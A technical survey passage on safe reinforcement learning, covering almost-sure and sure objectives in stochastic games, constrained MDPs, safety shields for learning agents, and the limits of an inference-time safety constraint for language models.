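| Cool | *Slow*: earn 1, stay at Cool. *Fast*: earn 2, then Cool or Warm with probability 0.5 each |
| Warm | *Rest*: earn 0, go to Cool. *Fast*: earn 3, then Warm or Hot with probability 0.5 each |
| Hot | *Rest*: earn 0, then Cool with probability 0.9 or Broken with probability 0.1 |

A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the strategy with the highest expected payoff runs the machine fast in both the Cool and Warm states. Its expected payoff starting from Cool is about 17.7, but it eventually breaks the machine with probability 1.

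If the machine must never break, the first step of the recipe excludes Hot, because the only move there might break the machine. It then deletes *Fast* at Warm, because that move might lead to Hot. The best remaining strategy runs fast at Cool and rests at Warm, and is worth about 13.8. Always running slowly is also safe, but is worth only 10.

For safety, the recipe keeps exactly the safe strategies, whatever the payoff function. Every strategy that uses only the remaining moves stays in the safe region, so it is safe. Any strategy that might use a deleted move has a positive chance of reaching a state where the player can no longer guarantee safety, so it fails the requirement. The same argument works against an opponent in a turn-based game, because the opponent has no moves out of the safe region.

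The first step doesn't use the rewards. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, build a learning method on this separation. A separate damage signal shows which moves are unsafe, and a standard algorithm then uses the rewards to learn which of the other moves to choose.

### Deadlines

A deadline becomes a safety objective if we add the elapsed time to the state. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a commuter who must get to work within 60 minutes and wants the shortest expected journey. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but heavy traffic can push it past 60. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. The commuter can do better than cycling by trying the train and going home for the bicycle after three delays in a row. This takes at most 58 minutes and about 37.45 on average.

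No positional strategy on the original map can do this, because the commuter has to remember the delays. The two-step recipe finds strategies that can when each state is a pair of a place and an elapsed time. It removes the option of driving at the start, and the option of waiting for another train once a further delay would leave too little time to cycle.

The number of pairs grows with the deadline's value rather than its number of digits, so the method takes pseudo-polynomial time. Bruyère and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely.

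### When the player has to make progress

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it works in the hall. A trip to its charger and back takes two steps and earns nothing. The robot must visit the charger infinitely often, and its payoff is its long-run average earnings per step.

The robot can always go and charge, so every state is almost-surely winning and the recipe deletes nothing. The second step then returns the strategy of working forever, which has an average of 1 and never visits the charger. Each step of work is harmless because the robot can still charge later. The robot breaks the requirement only if it puts off charging forever, and deleting individual moves cannot prevent that without also ruling out useful work.

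The robot can satisfy the requirement and still average 1 if it charges more and more rarely. Suppose it works for 1 step before the first trip, 2 before the second, 4 before the third and so on. After ten trips it has worked for 1,023 steps and spent 20 on trips, and after twenty trips it has worked for over a million and spent 40 on trips. But this strategy needs unbounded memory, because the robot has to count longer and longer stretches. With finite memory, a robot that keeps charging spends a fixed positive fraction of its time on trips, so its average stays below 1.

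A slightly lower target removes the need for infinite memory. To average more than 0.98, the robot can go to the charger with probability 0.01 at each step in the hall, which gives an average of $0.99/1.01\approx 0.9802$. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, prove that randomised positional strategies suffice in an MDP when a parity objective is combined with an average strictly above a threshold. Deterministic strategies may need exponential memory. For an average above $1-10^{-9}$, for instance, a deterministic robot has to count to about two billion between trips. With an opponent, randomised strategies also need memory, but at most one memory state for each even priority.

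For long-run averages in an MDP, the method can be corrected using end components. If the smallest priority in an end component is even, the player can satisfy the parity objective without lowering the long-run average, by alternating between ever longer stretches of payoff-maximising play and visits to a state with that priority. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that searches for such components one even priority at a time, keeps those whose best average meets the threshold, and checks whether the player can almost surely reach them.

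The robot that waits ever longer between charges meets its specification, but a real one would run out of power. If the designer instead requires a trip to the charger after at most 98 steps of work, the objective becomes a safety objective on pairs of a state and a counter. The recipe is then exact again, and the best average payoff is 0.98.

Another option is to model the battery explicitly and require that its charge never drop below zero. A positive average does not guarantee this. If each step adds 2 units or removes 1 with equal probability, the average gain is 0.5 with probability 1, but a battery that starts with $c$ units can still drop below zero after $c+1$ losses in a row. As with every safety objective, random moves can be treated as an adversary's moves. Chatterjee and Doyen show that combining this requirement with a parity objective makes even the one-player problem at least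 as hard as solving parity games.

### The cheapest way to reach a goal

In the stochastic shortest path problem, a player looks for the strategy with the lowest expected cost among those that reach a goal with probability 1. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) calls a strategy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.

The two-step method works if every step has a positive cost. A strategy with a positive probability of never reaching the goal has infinite expected cost, because the cost keeps growing on every play that never reaches it. The minimiser therefore avoids such strategies.

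This argument fails when some moves cost nothing. Suppose waiting costs 0 and going to the goal costs 3. The minimiser then waits forever. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes this problem for cycles of zero cost. One remedy is to add a small cost $\varepsilon$ to every step, so that waiting forever has infinite cost, while going costs $3+\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ must be small enough not to change the choice between proper strategies. If one route takes a single step and costs 3, and another takes 100 steps and costs 2.9, an $\varepsilon$ above about 0.001 makes the player wrongly choose the single-step route.

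Negative costs, which represent earnings on the way, add another difficulty, because a player who can earn money on average before arriving can lower the expected cost without limit by arriving later. A fair bet also makes this possible. With unlimited credit, a player who keeps betting 1 on a fair coin will, with probability 1, be ahead by any chosen amount at some point, and can go to the goal then. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) classifies end components by whether they let a player lower the expected cost without limit, and uses this to solve the problem in polynomial time for arbitrary integer costs.

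They also study a probability-one version, in which the player must almost surely reach one of several targets with at least the balance required there. This problem is as hard as solving mean-payoff games. In this setting, the expectation problem is easier, because the probability-one problem depends on the running total when the player reaches a target.

The sign of the costs matters even more when some information is hidden. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* proves that no algorithm can approximate the lowest expected cost in every POMDP if costs may be positive or negative. If all costs are positive, an algorithm can approximate it, but this optimal cost may be doubly exponential in the size of the POMDP.

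### Objectives in order of priority

A designer may want a second objective only to break ties in the first. This is the order of lexicographic utility, applied to the probabilities of meeting several objectives. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rescue robot that should save as many people as possible and, among the ways of doing so, use the least energy.

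Their algorithm takes the objectives in order and deletes every move that lowers the best achievable probability for the current one. Deletion alone has the same weakness as the two-step recipe. Suppose a robot's first objective is to reach its dock and its second is never to scratch the door. It can wait, or go to the dock with a 1/4 chance of scratching the door on the way. Waiting does not lower the best achievable probability of docking, so the first deletion keeps both moves. Waiting forever is then the best choice for the second objective, but the robot should go, because otherwise it never docks.

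Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by counting the second objective only on plays that reach a state where the first is settled. The resulting strategies are deterministic and need memory only to record which objectives the play has already met or violated. An order of priority, like lexicographic utility, suits objectives that the designer would never trade against each other. It still ranks strategies even when none meets the first objective with probability 1.

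### Guarantees that don't rely on the probabilities

A probability-one guarantee can fail if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. Bruyère and colleagues therefore use two descriptions of the environment. A strategy must meet the guarantee against an adversary who can make any possible move, while its expected payoff is calculated from a probabilistic model of the environment's usual behaviour. They use the term *beyond worst-case synthesis* for the search for a strategy that does well on both. The commuter's plan is an example of such a strategy, because it meets the deadline even if every train is late.

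The method for long-run averages is different, because a player can make up for earlier losses. Suppose a safe investment pays 1 per step and a risky one pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. The player wants the highest expected average, but the average must be at least 0.9 on every possible play. Always choosing the risky investment gives an average of 2 with probability 1, but an endless run of zeros is possible.

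The player can instead choose the risky investment 100 times and then check the average payoff. If it is less than 0.9, the player makes 900 safe investments, which bring the average for the whole stretch to at least 0.9 even if all 100 risky investments returned zero. Then the player starts again. The safe investments are needed less than once in a hundred million rounds, so the expected average is within one millionth of 2.

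In larger games, Bruyère and colleagues first remove the states from which the player cannot ensure the worst-case average. They then sort the end components by whether the player can ensure that average without leaving the component. A component with a high expected average is useless to a finite-memory strategy if the player must eventually leave it to keep the guarantee. The algorithm takes polynomial time apart from its calls to a solver for mean-payoff games, so it runs in quasi-polynomial time with the October 2026 algorithms. Strategies with infinite memory can achieve more than those with finite memory here, unlike in the deadline problem.

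*Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (Clemente and Raskin, 2015) extends the method to several payoffs at once. In one of its examples, a controller that always uses the low-energy configuration needs an average of 3 units of energy per task, but up to 60 units of time. A controller that guarantees an average time of 24 handles one task in that configuration for every three in a faster one, which raises the expected energy to 14.

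They also show that the problem is easier if the guarantee only has to hold with probability 1. For several averages, it is coNP-complete with sure guarantees, but with almost-sure ones it can be solved in polynomial time and finite-memory strategies are enough. An almost-sure guarantee is the better choice if the designer trusts the model's list of possible outcomes and can ignore endless bad luck that has probability zero. A sure guarantee is worth the extra computation if the model might omit a possible outcome.

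### Sure and almost-sure requirements together

Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016) point out in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* that a player can make up for a bad stretch with averages but not with parity objectives. Repeatedly switching between two strategies may itself violate a parity objective.

*Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, by Doyen and Guha, addresses the problem of meeting one parity objective surely and another almost surely. A server that makes backups illustrates why this is hard. A quick backup succeeds with probability 1/2, and an emergency backup always succeeds. The server must complete infinitely many backups on every possible play and, with probability 1, use the emergency method only finitely often.

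If the server uses only quick backups, it meets both requirements with probability 1 but violates the sure requirement on the play where every quick backup fails. Instead, the server can try the quick method up to $n$ times for its $n$th backup and use the emergency method only if every attempt fails, which has probability $1/2^n$. These probabilities add up to 1, so the server makes one emergency backup on average over an infinite play, and finitely many with probability 1. If the quick method fails every time, the emergency backups still satisfy the sure requirement.

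A server with finite memory cannot do this, because it would have to use the emergency method after some bounded number of failures, and with probability 1 such a run of failures would occur infinitely often.

Doyen and Guha give a recursive algorithm that constructs such strategies for two-player games. Earlier algorithms tried every positional strategy of the opponent and gave no winning strategy for the player. The new algorithm still takes exponential time in the worst case, but polynomial time if the number of priorities in both objectives is fixed. Finite memory is enough when the almost-sure requirement is a Büchi objective. These results do not depend on the sizes of the transition probabilities.

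Now suppose that once the server switches to the emergency method, it makes a backup at every step forever, at a cost of 10 per step. Ordinary work costs 1 per step, and a quick attempt costs 10. This is a simplified version of an example by Almagor and colleagues. If the server allows $n+10$ quick attempts for its $n$th backup, the probability that it ever switches is below 0.001. If it also works for longer and longer between backups, its expected long-run cost is at most about 1.009. Allowing more attempts brings the cost as close to 1 as desired, but no strategy that meets the sure requirement attains 1, and every such strategy with finite memory costs 10.

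The permanent version also has a gap between limit-sure and almost-sure winning. The server can make the probability of ever switching arbitrarily small but not zero, because it must switch after some finite run of failures. In *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, Chatterjee and Piterman (2018) prove that this gap can occur in finite MDPs when a strategy must also meet a sure requirement. Without a sure requirement, limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide for parity objectives in every finite turn-based game.

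*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) allows the required probability for the second objective to be below 1. Doyen and Guha note that the corresponding problem for two-player games is still open.

### Several qualitative requirements

A requirement may also be that an event happens with probability 1, or that it happens with positive probability. If a robot must visit several rooms with probability 1, the order of its visits matters when entering one room closes off another. With $n$ rooms, there are $2^n$ possible sets of visited rooms to track.

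*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) shows that such problems are PSPACE-complete when the player must meet every requirement on a list, so they can be solved with polynomial memory, though probably not in polynomial time. They are also PSPACE-complete when meeting one requirement is enough, and for any mixture of "and" and "or" in which the requirements are all almost-sure or all positive.

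Allowing both kinds in the same mixture makes the problem harder. It is then at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can solve the general case.

In some of these games, neither player has a winning strategy. Suppose a fair coin decides which player moves, and that player picks left or right. Player 1 wins if both players' strategies choose left with positive probability, or if neither does. Once either player's strategy is fixed, the other can choose one that wins against it. Randomising doesn't help, because the winning condition depends on the strategies' supports, not on the outcome of a single play.

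This form suits specifications with assumptions, such as "if the network delivers every message with probability 1, then every request gets an answer with probability 1". A designer who can write the specification as a plain list of requirements avoids the harder cases.

The main combinations need the following memory and computing effort, where NP ∩ coNP stands for problems in both NP and co-NP.

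| Requirement | Second goal | Players | Memory | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost-sure safety | Highest discounted or average payoff | One | None | Polynomial |
| Almost-sure parity | Average of at least $t$ | One | Can be infinite | Polynomial |
| Sure deadline | Low expected time | One, plus a worst-case adversary | Pseudo-polynomial | Pseudo-polynomial, NP-hard |
| Sure average | High expected average | One, plus a worst-case adversary | Infinite memory can help | NP ∩ coNP |
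| Sure parity | Low expected average cost | One | Can be infinite | NP ∩ coNP |
| Sure parity | Almost-sure parity | One | Can be infinite | NP ∩ coNP |
| Sure parity | Almost-sure parity | Two | Can be infinite | coNP-complete |
| Fixed number of reachability and safety objectives in order of priority | None | Two | Which objectives are settled | NP ∩ coNP |
| Almost-sure reachability of several targets | None | Two | Which targets play has reached | PSPACE-complete |

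### Bounding the expected cost instead

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement. A constrained MDP gives each step a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, a budget of 0.1 permits a crash in one run in ten. If a worse crash costs 10, the same budget permits it in one run in a hundred.

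The best strategy may randomise to use its whole risk budget. Suppose a safe route yields 10, while a risky one yields 100 with probability 0.8 and otherwise crashes and yields nothing. If the crash probability may be at most 0.1, the best strategy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin. This gives an expected payoff of 45, but exposes half the runs to twice the permitted risk.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of constraint in a simple example. At each step, an agent can go left, which earns 1 and causes 1 unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If the total damage must be at most 5 with probability 1, the best strategy is to go left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must be at most 5, the agent can go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both strategies earn 5 on average,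 but the second causes more than 5 units of damage in about a third of runs and at least 20 units in about one run in 40.

The second strategy is positional, and a constrained MDP always has an optimal positional strategy if randomising is allowed. The first has to keep count of the damage. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining damage budget to the state, just as the commuter adds the elapsed time. The limit on damage then becomes a safety objective, and the two-step recipe applies. *Saute RL* (2022) also adds the remaining budget to the state, and makes the cost infinite once the agent exceeds it. Any strategy with a finite expected cost then stays within the budget with probability 1.

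An expected-cost constraint with a budget of zero is a probability-one constraint, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. For any larger budget the two constraints differ, and discounting can widen the difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 230 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.099, so an agent that is certain to crash then still meets a budget of 0.1.

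Claims of high-probability safety need careful reading for the same reason. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every strategy its method tries during learning keeps the expected cost within the budget. That probability is over the learning process, and individual runs can still exceed the budget because the constraint applies only to expected cost. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes expected-cost constraints from chance constraints, which require a run to stay safe throughout with at least a given probability.

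An expected-cost budget makes sense when costs add up across runs and a low-cost run can offset a high-cost one, as with fuel or wear in a large fleet. It is also useful when every strategy carries some risk. When one bad run would do irreparable harm, other runs cannot offset it, so a limit on every run is the better requirement if some strategy can meet it.

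## Shields: enforcing probability-one safety on a learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent has to try actions to find out where they lead, so it will sometimes take dangerous ones, especially early in training. The trained agent is often a neural network, and nobody can tell by inspecting it which actions it will choose. A shield is a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect. The designer computes the safe region in advance, and the shield blocks every action that might lead out of it.

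Probability-one safety is well suited to shielding. The safe region depends only on which transitions are possible, so the designer doesn't have to estimate their probabilities. The guarantee holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, even at random, so nobody has to analyse the network, and an untrained agent is as safe as a trained one. A nonzero limit on the probability of failure is harder to enforce, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done in other situations.

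### A shield for a slippery grid

Suppose a robot works in the following part of a warehouse.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row A | A1, cold store | Pit | A3 | A4 |
| Row B | B1, cold store | B2 | B3 | Shelf |

At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring cell, but never into a wall or the shelf. The floor is slippery, so with probability $p$ the robot slides one extra cell if there is room. It must never enter the pit or spend more than three steps in a row in the cold store.

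The designer starts with an abstract model, which lists the possible outcomes of each move and leaves out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the robot's load and its rewards. Only three moves have two outcomes. Going west from A4 leads to A3 or the pit, going west from B3 leads to B2 or B1, and going east from B1 leads to B2 or B3.

The cold store rule depends on the past, so the designer also needs a safety automaton, a small machine that follows the play and enters an error state when the robot breaks a rule. Here it counts the robot's consecutive steps in the cold store and enters the error state at the fourth, or when the robot falls into the pit. Pairing each cell with its possible counts gives ten states plus the error state.

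The backward search for safety games starts from the error state and treats slips as an opponent's moves. It adds A4 to the losing states because the only move there may end in the pit. It also adds A1 with a count of 3, because going east leads into the pit and going south leads to a fourth step in the cold store. In each of the other eight states, the robot has a move that is certain to keep it within those eight, so they form the winning region. The shield permits exactly the moves that cannot leave this region.

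| Cell | Steps in the cold store | Permitted | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 1 or 2 | South | East |
| B1 | 1 | North, east | None |
| B1 | 2 or 3 | East | North |
| B2 | 0 | East, west | North |
| B3 | 0 | North, west | None |
| A3 | 0 | South | East, west |

At run time, the shield only tracks the count and looks up the current row. Suppose the robot goes west from B3 and slides to B1. The count is now 1, so the robot may go north to A1 and then back south to B1. If the agent then chooses north again, the shield replaces that choice with east, because the count has reached 3.

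This calculation depends only on whether $p$ is positive, so slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.0001 give the same shield, even though the risk of falling on a visit to A4 is 1,000 times as high in the first case. If $p$ were 0, A4 would be safe and the shield would allow the robot to go east from A3.

### Experiments with absolute guarantees

This construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017). They prove that an agent behind such a shield never violates the specification as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action creates a risk that no later choice can remove.

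One of their experiments uses a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The model contains these ranges but no probabilities. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would take the level from 94 litres to 100. Computing the shield took less than a second. Two standard learning algorithms found the best strategy both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

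In a driving simulation, the unshielded car was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. In a grid with bombs, an unshielded agent that received large penalties for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the shielded agent.

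A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let the agent choose freely and replace unsafe choices. The second method works even with an agent that has finished training. But if the agent trains with such a shield, it may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training.

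The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates shielding on a drone that delivers packages while a second drone flies nearby. The shield guards against the worst case, in which the second drone tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds whatever that drone does. Over five training runs, the shielded agent never violated safety and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

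*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also averages its results over five runs. In a grid with slippery cells next to lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, it never learned to escape a pursuer, so its reward stayed low.

These simulations are small, and shields don't always speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can hinder exploration and that an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states. They report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones. For continuous spaces, *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a way to verify that the shield can always find a safe action. In its navigation experiments, the shield did not lower the agent's success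 rate.

A shield can also be hard to understand, because an algorithm generates it. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees to explain why a shield blocks an action. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield.

### Shields for agents with hidden information

If the agent can't observe the state, the shield can track the belief support, the set of states the system might be in. It blocks every action that might lead to a support from which no strategy meets the requirement. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* computes such shields with a solver for logical constraints. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines these shields with deep reinforcement learning.

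In the two-door game with a sensor that is usually silent but never wrong, this shield blocks both doors until the sensor gives a signal, then permits the correct one. The shield also lets the agent keep listening, so the shield alone doesn't ensure that the agent reaches Goal. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its target almost surely if it takes every permitted action infinitely often wherever it has infinitely many opportunities to do so. Choosing at random among the permitted actions satisfies this condition.

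Carr and colleagues also tested agents that received the belief support but had no shield. These agents learned somewhat faster than agents without this information, but still took unsafe actions. Even fully trained agents were sometimes unsafe without a shield. When the shield was gradually switched off after training, the agents kept most of what they had learned. Switching it off removes the guarantee, however, and Carr and colleagues recommend it only when entering a bad state would be unfortunate rather than dangerous.

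*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same kind of requirement, and its partial model is also the graph without the probabilities.

### When every action carries some risk

In the two-door game with the noisy sensor, a shield that only had to avoid Trap would make the agent listen forever, no matter how sure it became which door was right.

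The main objection to absolute shields is that they can be too restrictive. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and the shield cannot permit any action. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in that case. If the winning region is not empty but contains only a few harmless actions, the agent stays safe but does nothing useful.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measures how restrictive these shields are. In one test, set in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, an agent trained only for reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The absolute shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's actions. In a power-management problem, however, it still allowed 77% of a similar agent's actions, so how much the shield restricts an agent depends on the problem.

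Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, permit actions that are not much riskier than the safest one. Let $r(a)$ be the probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible, and let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest such probability among the available actions. The shield permits $a$ when

$$\delta\, r(a)\le r_{\min},$$

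where the designer chooses $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.5$, the agent may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta=1$, only the safest actions remain. There is always at least one permitted action, so the agent never gets stuck.

This rule doesn't help when some action has no risk, because then $r_{\min}=0$ and the shield blocks every risky action for any $\delta$ above 0. In the slippery grid, it would still prevent the robot from going east from A3, however small $p$ is. Heck and colleagues found that this shield behaved exactly like the absolute shield on all their test problems.

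Könighofer and colleagues instead permit an action if the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next $h$ steps is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, their rule lets the robot visit A4 if the slip probability is 0.0001 but not if it is 0.1, so the designer again needs to know the probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues limit the number of steps because, over unlimited time, even a very unlikely failure may eventually happen with probability one.

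In the second drone demonstration, wind blows the drone off course with probability 0.05, and the lookahead is 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest route, close to the buildings. With the absolute shield ($\varepsilon=0$), it flew all the way around them and earned less reward. With $\varepsilon=0.03$ or $0.05$, it flew between them, keeping slightly farther away than it did without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the absolute shield.

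Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. The shield used a ten-step lookahead. These are the agent's win rates over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

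Looking ten steps ahead did not prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. In the largest maze the agent never won, though the shield improved its average score from about −129 to 340. Computing that shield took more than five hours on one processor.

### How small permitted risks add up

These threshold shields evaluate each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing forces it to. If $p=0.0001$ and the shield permits visits to A4, a robot that keeps moving between A3 and A4 eventually falls into the pit with probability 1, just as the machine that always runs fast eventually breaks.

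Könighofer and colleagues show the same effect over only four steps. At each step, action $A$ is safe and action $B$ leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may plan to use $B$ only once. But each time $B$ turns out well, the agent could still avoid all further risk by choosing $A$, so the shield permits $B$ again. An agent that always chooses $B$ fails with probability $1-0.9^4$, about 34%.

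Keeping track of past risks helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield of the usual kind can enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 while permitting every strategy that respects it. Suppose a fair coin sends the robot to the left or the right room. Each room has one safe action and one that leads to certain disaster, and the limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5. A strategy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit. But a shield that permits both such strategies also permits taking the disastrous action in both rooms, which always ends in disaster, because the shield has no information in one room about what the robot would have done in the other. With a limit of 0, this problem disappears because each disastrous action violates the limit by itself.

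Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that respect the limit but permit only some of the acceptable strategies. Their online version starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices the agent tried to make, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It has to wait until the run ends because updating earlier could permit the disastrous action on the left in runs that go left and on the right in runs that go right, and so exceed the limit.

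In the corridor with the pit, these shields allowed about 20% of the agent's actions with a risk limit of 0.1 and more than 90% with a limit of 0.2. In the power-management problem, they kept the risk within a limit of 0.01 while allowing 79% of the actions. In the same problem, a shield that limited only the risk added by each action allowed every action, and the risk was 0.479.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the impossibility result by making the agent declare more of its plan. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the risk limit. Each time it acts, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the expected value of these budgets must not exceed its current budget. In the two-room example, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, since the average is 0.5. The shield then permits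 the disastrous action only on the left. Under mild assumptions, the shield permits exactly the strategies that meet the risk limit. With an initial budget of 0, every possible next state must also get 0, which gives the absolute shield.

Their method also works when the probabilities are known only to within ranges. It assumes an opponent picks the probabilities from those ranges. If the ranges are estimated from samples, the safety guarantee holds with high confidence. In their experiments, existing shields based on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes broke the limit.

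Such a limit applies to each run separately, so failures can add up during training. An agent that trains for 10,000 runs with a risk limit of 0.01 per run may fail 100 times on average. With an absolute shield and a correct model, the expected number of failures is zero no matter how long training lasts.

### Almost-sure constraints for language models

A language model that samples from its full output distribution gives every token, the unit of text it produces at each step, a positive probability. It can therefore produce any text, including unsafe text, so probability-one safety requires an outside constraint. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes InferenceGuard, which constrains the model's responses without retraining it.

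They treat writing a response as an MDP. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and each action adds a token. A second model, trained to recognise harmful text, assigns every token a safety cost of at least 0, and the total discounted cost must not exceed a budget $d$. As in *Saute RL*, the remaining budget becomes part of the state, and the cost of the task becomes infinite once the budget runs out. If $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $\lambda$ the discount factor, the remaining budget $z_t$ starts at $d$ and changes by

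$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\lambda}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ adjusts for discounting, because later costs count for less.

Ji and colleagues' theorem extends the guarantee of *Saute RL* to language models. If an optimal strategy for this MDP has finite expected cost, that strategy stays within the budget almost surely. They explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which would describe limit-sure winning, but the theorem gives a probability of exactly 1.

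Ji and colleagues' program generates several possible continuations at a time and keeps those with the best scores, rather than computing this optimal strategy. A small network predicts whether each unfinished response will stay within the budget. Continuations that seem likely to exceed it get a large but finite penalty, so the program can still choose one if it finds nothing better. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not establish how many samples the search needs to find a safe response.

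On a standard set of safety prompts with a budget of 10, the method kept 91.04% of responses within the budget for Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, and all of them for Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. These were the highest safety rates among the methods compared. But about 9% of the Alpaca responses exceeded the budget, so the probability-one guarantee doesn't carry over to the program. Beaver's perfect score doesn't establish the guarantee for that model either, because the test was finite.

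The "almost surely" in the title also depends on the cost model. A harmful response that this model scores as harmless counts as safe, both in the theorem and in the experiments, which measure safety with the same kind of score. The theorem also assumes that every prompt has at least one response within the budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model misbehave, to future work.

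### What a shield assumes

A shield's guarantee depends on the model containing every possible transition. Suppose the warehouse robot can also drift sideways, so that going north from B1 sometimes takes it into the pit. The shield described above permits this move because the model doesn't include the drift. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding bad states remains correct if the model contains extra transitions that never happen, although it may block more moves than necessary. If the agent must also reach a target, extra transitions can make the target seem reachable when it isn't, so the guarantee then requires the model to contain exactly the transitions that can happen.

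A shield can stop restricting the agent once the environment does something that its model rules out. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent counts as having won at that point, so the shield permits every action from then on. A practical system therefore needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing or taking the safest action available.

The designer also has to label the unsafe states correctly. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacles. In InferenceGuard, a learned cost model fills the role of these labels, and it can make mistakes.

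Finally, the abstraction has to cover everything the real system can do. The only input to the simulated car's shield is which walls are less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so its turning radius is about 23 pixels. It can therefore turn away in time even when heading straight for a wall. If worn tyres reduced the maximum turn to 2.5 degrees, the radius would grow to about 69 pixels, and the same shield could let the car get too close to a wall to avoid a crash.

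If the dynamics are unknown, a shield has to learn about them first. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) guarantees safety from the beginning of training if it is given the full transition probabilities. Without a model, it learns to estimate how dangerous each situation is, and guarantees only that these estimates converge. A designer can also compile the list of possible transitions from data, but the list may omit transitions too rare to have occurred yet.

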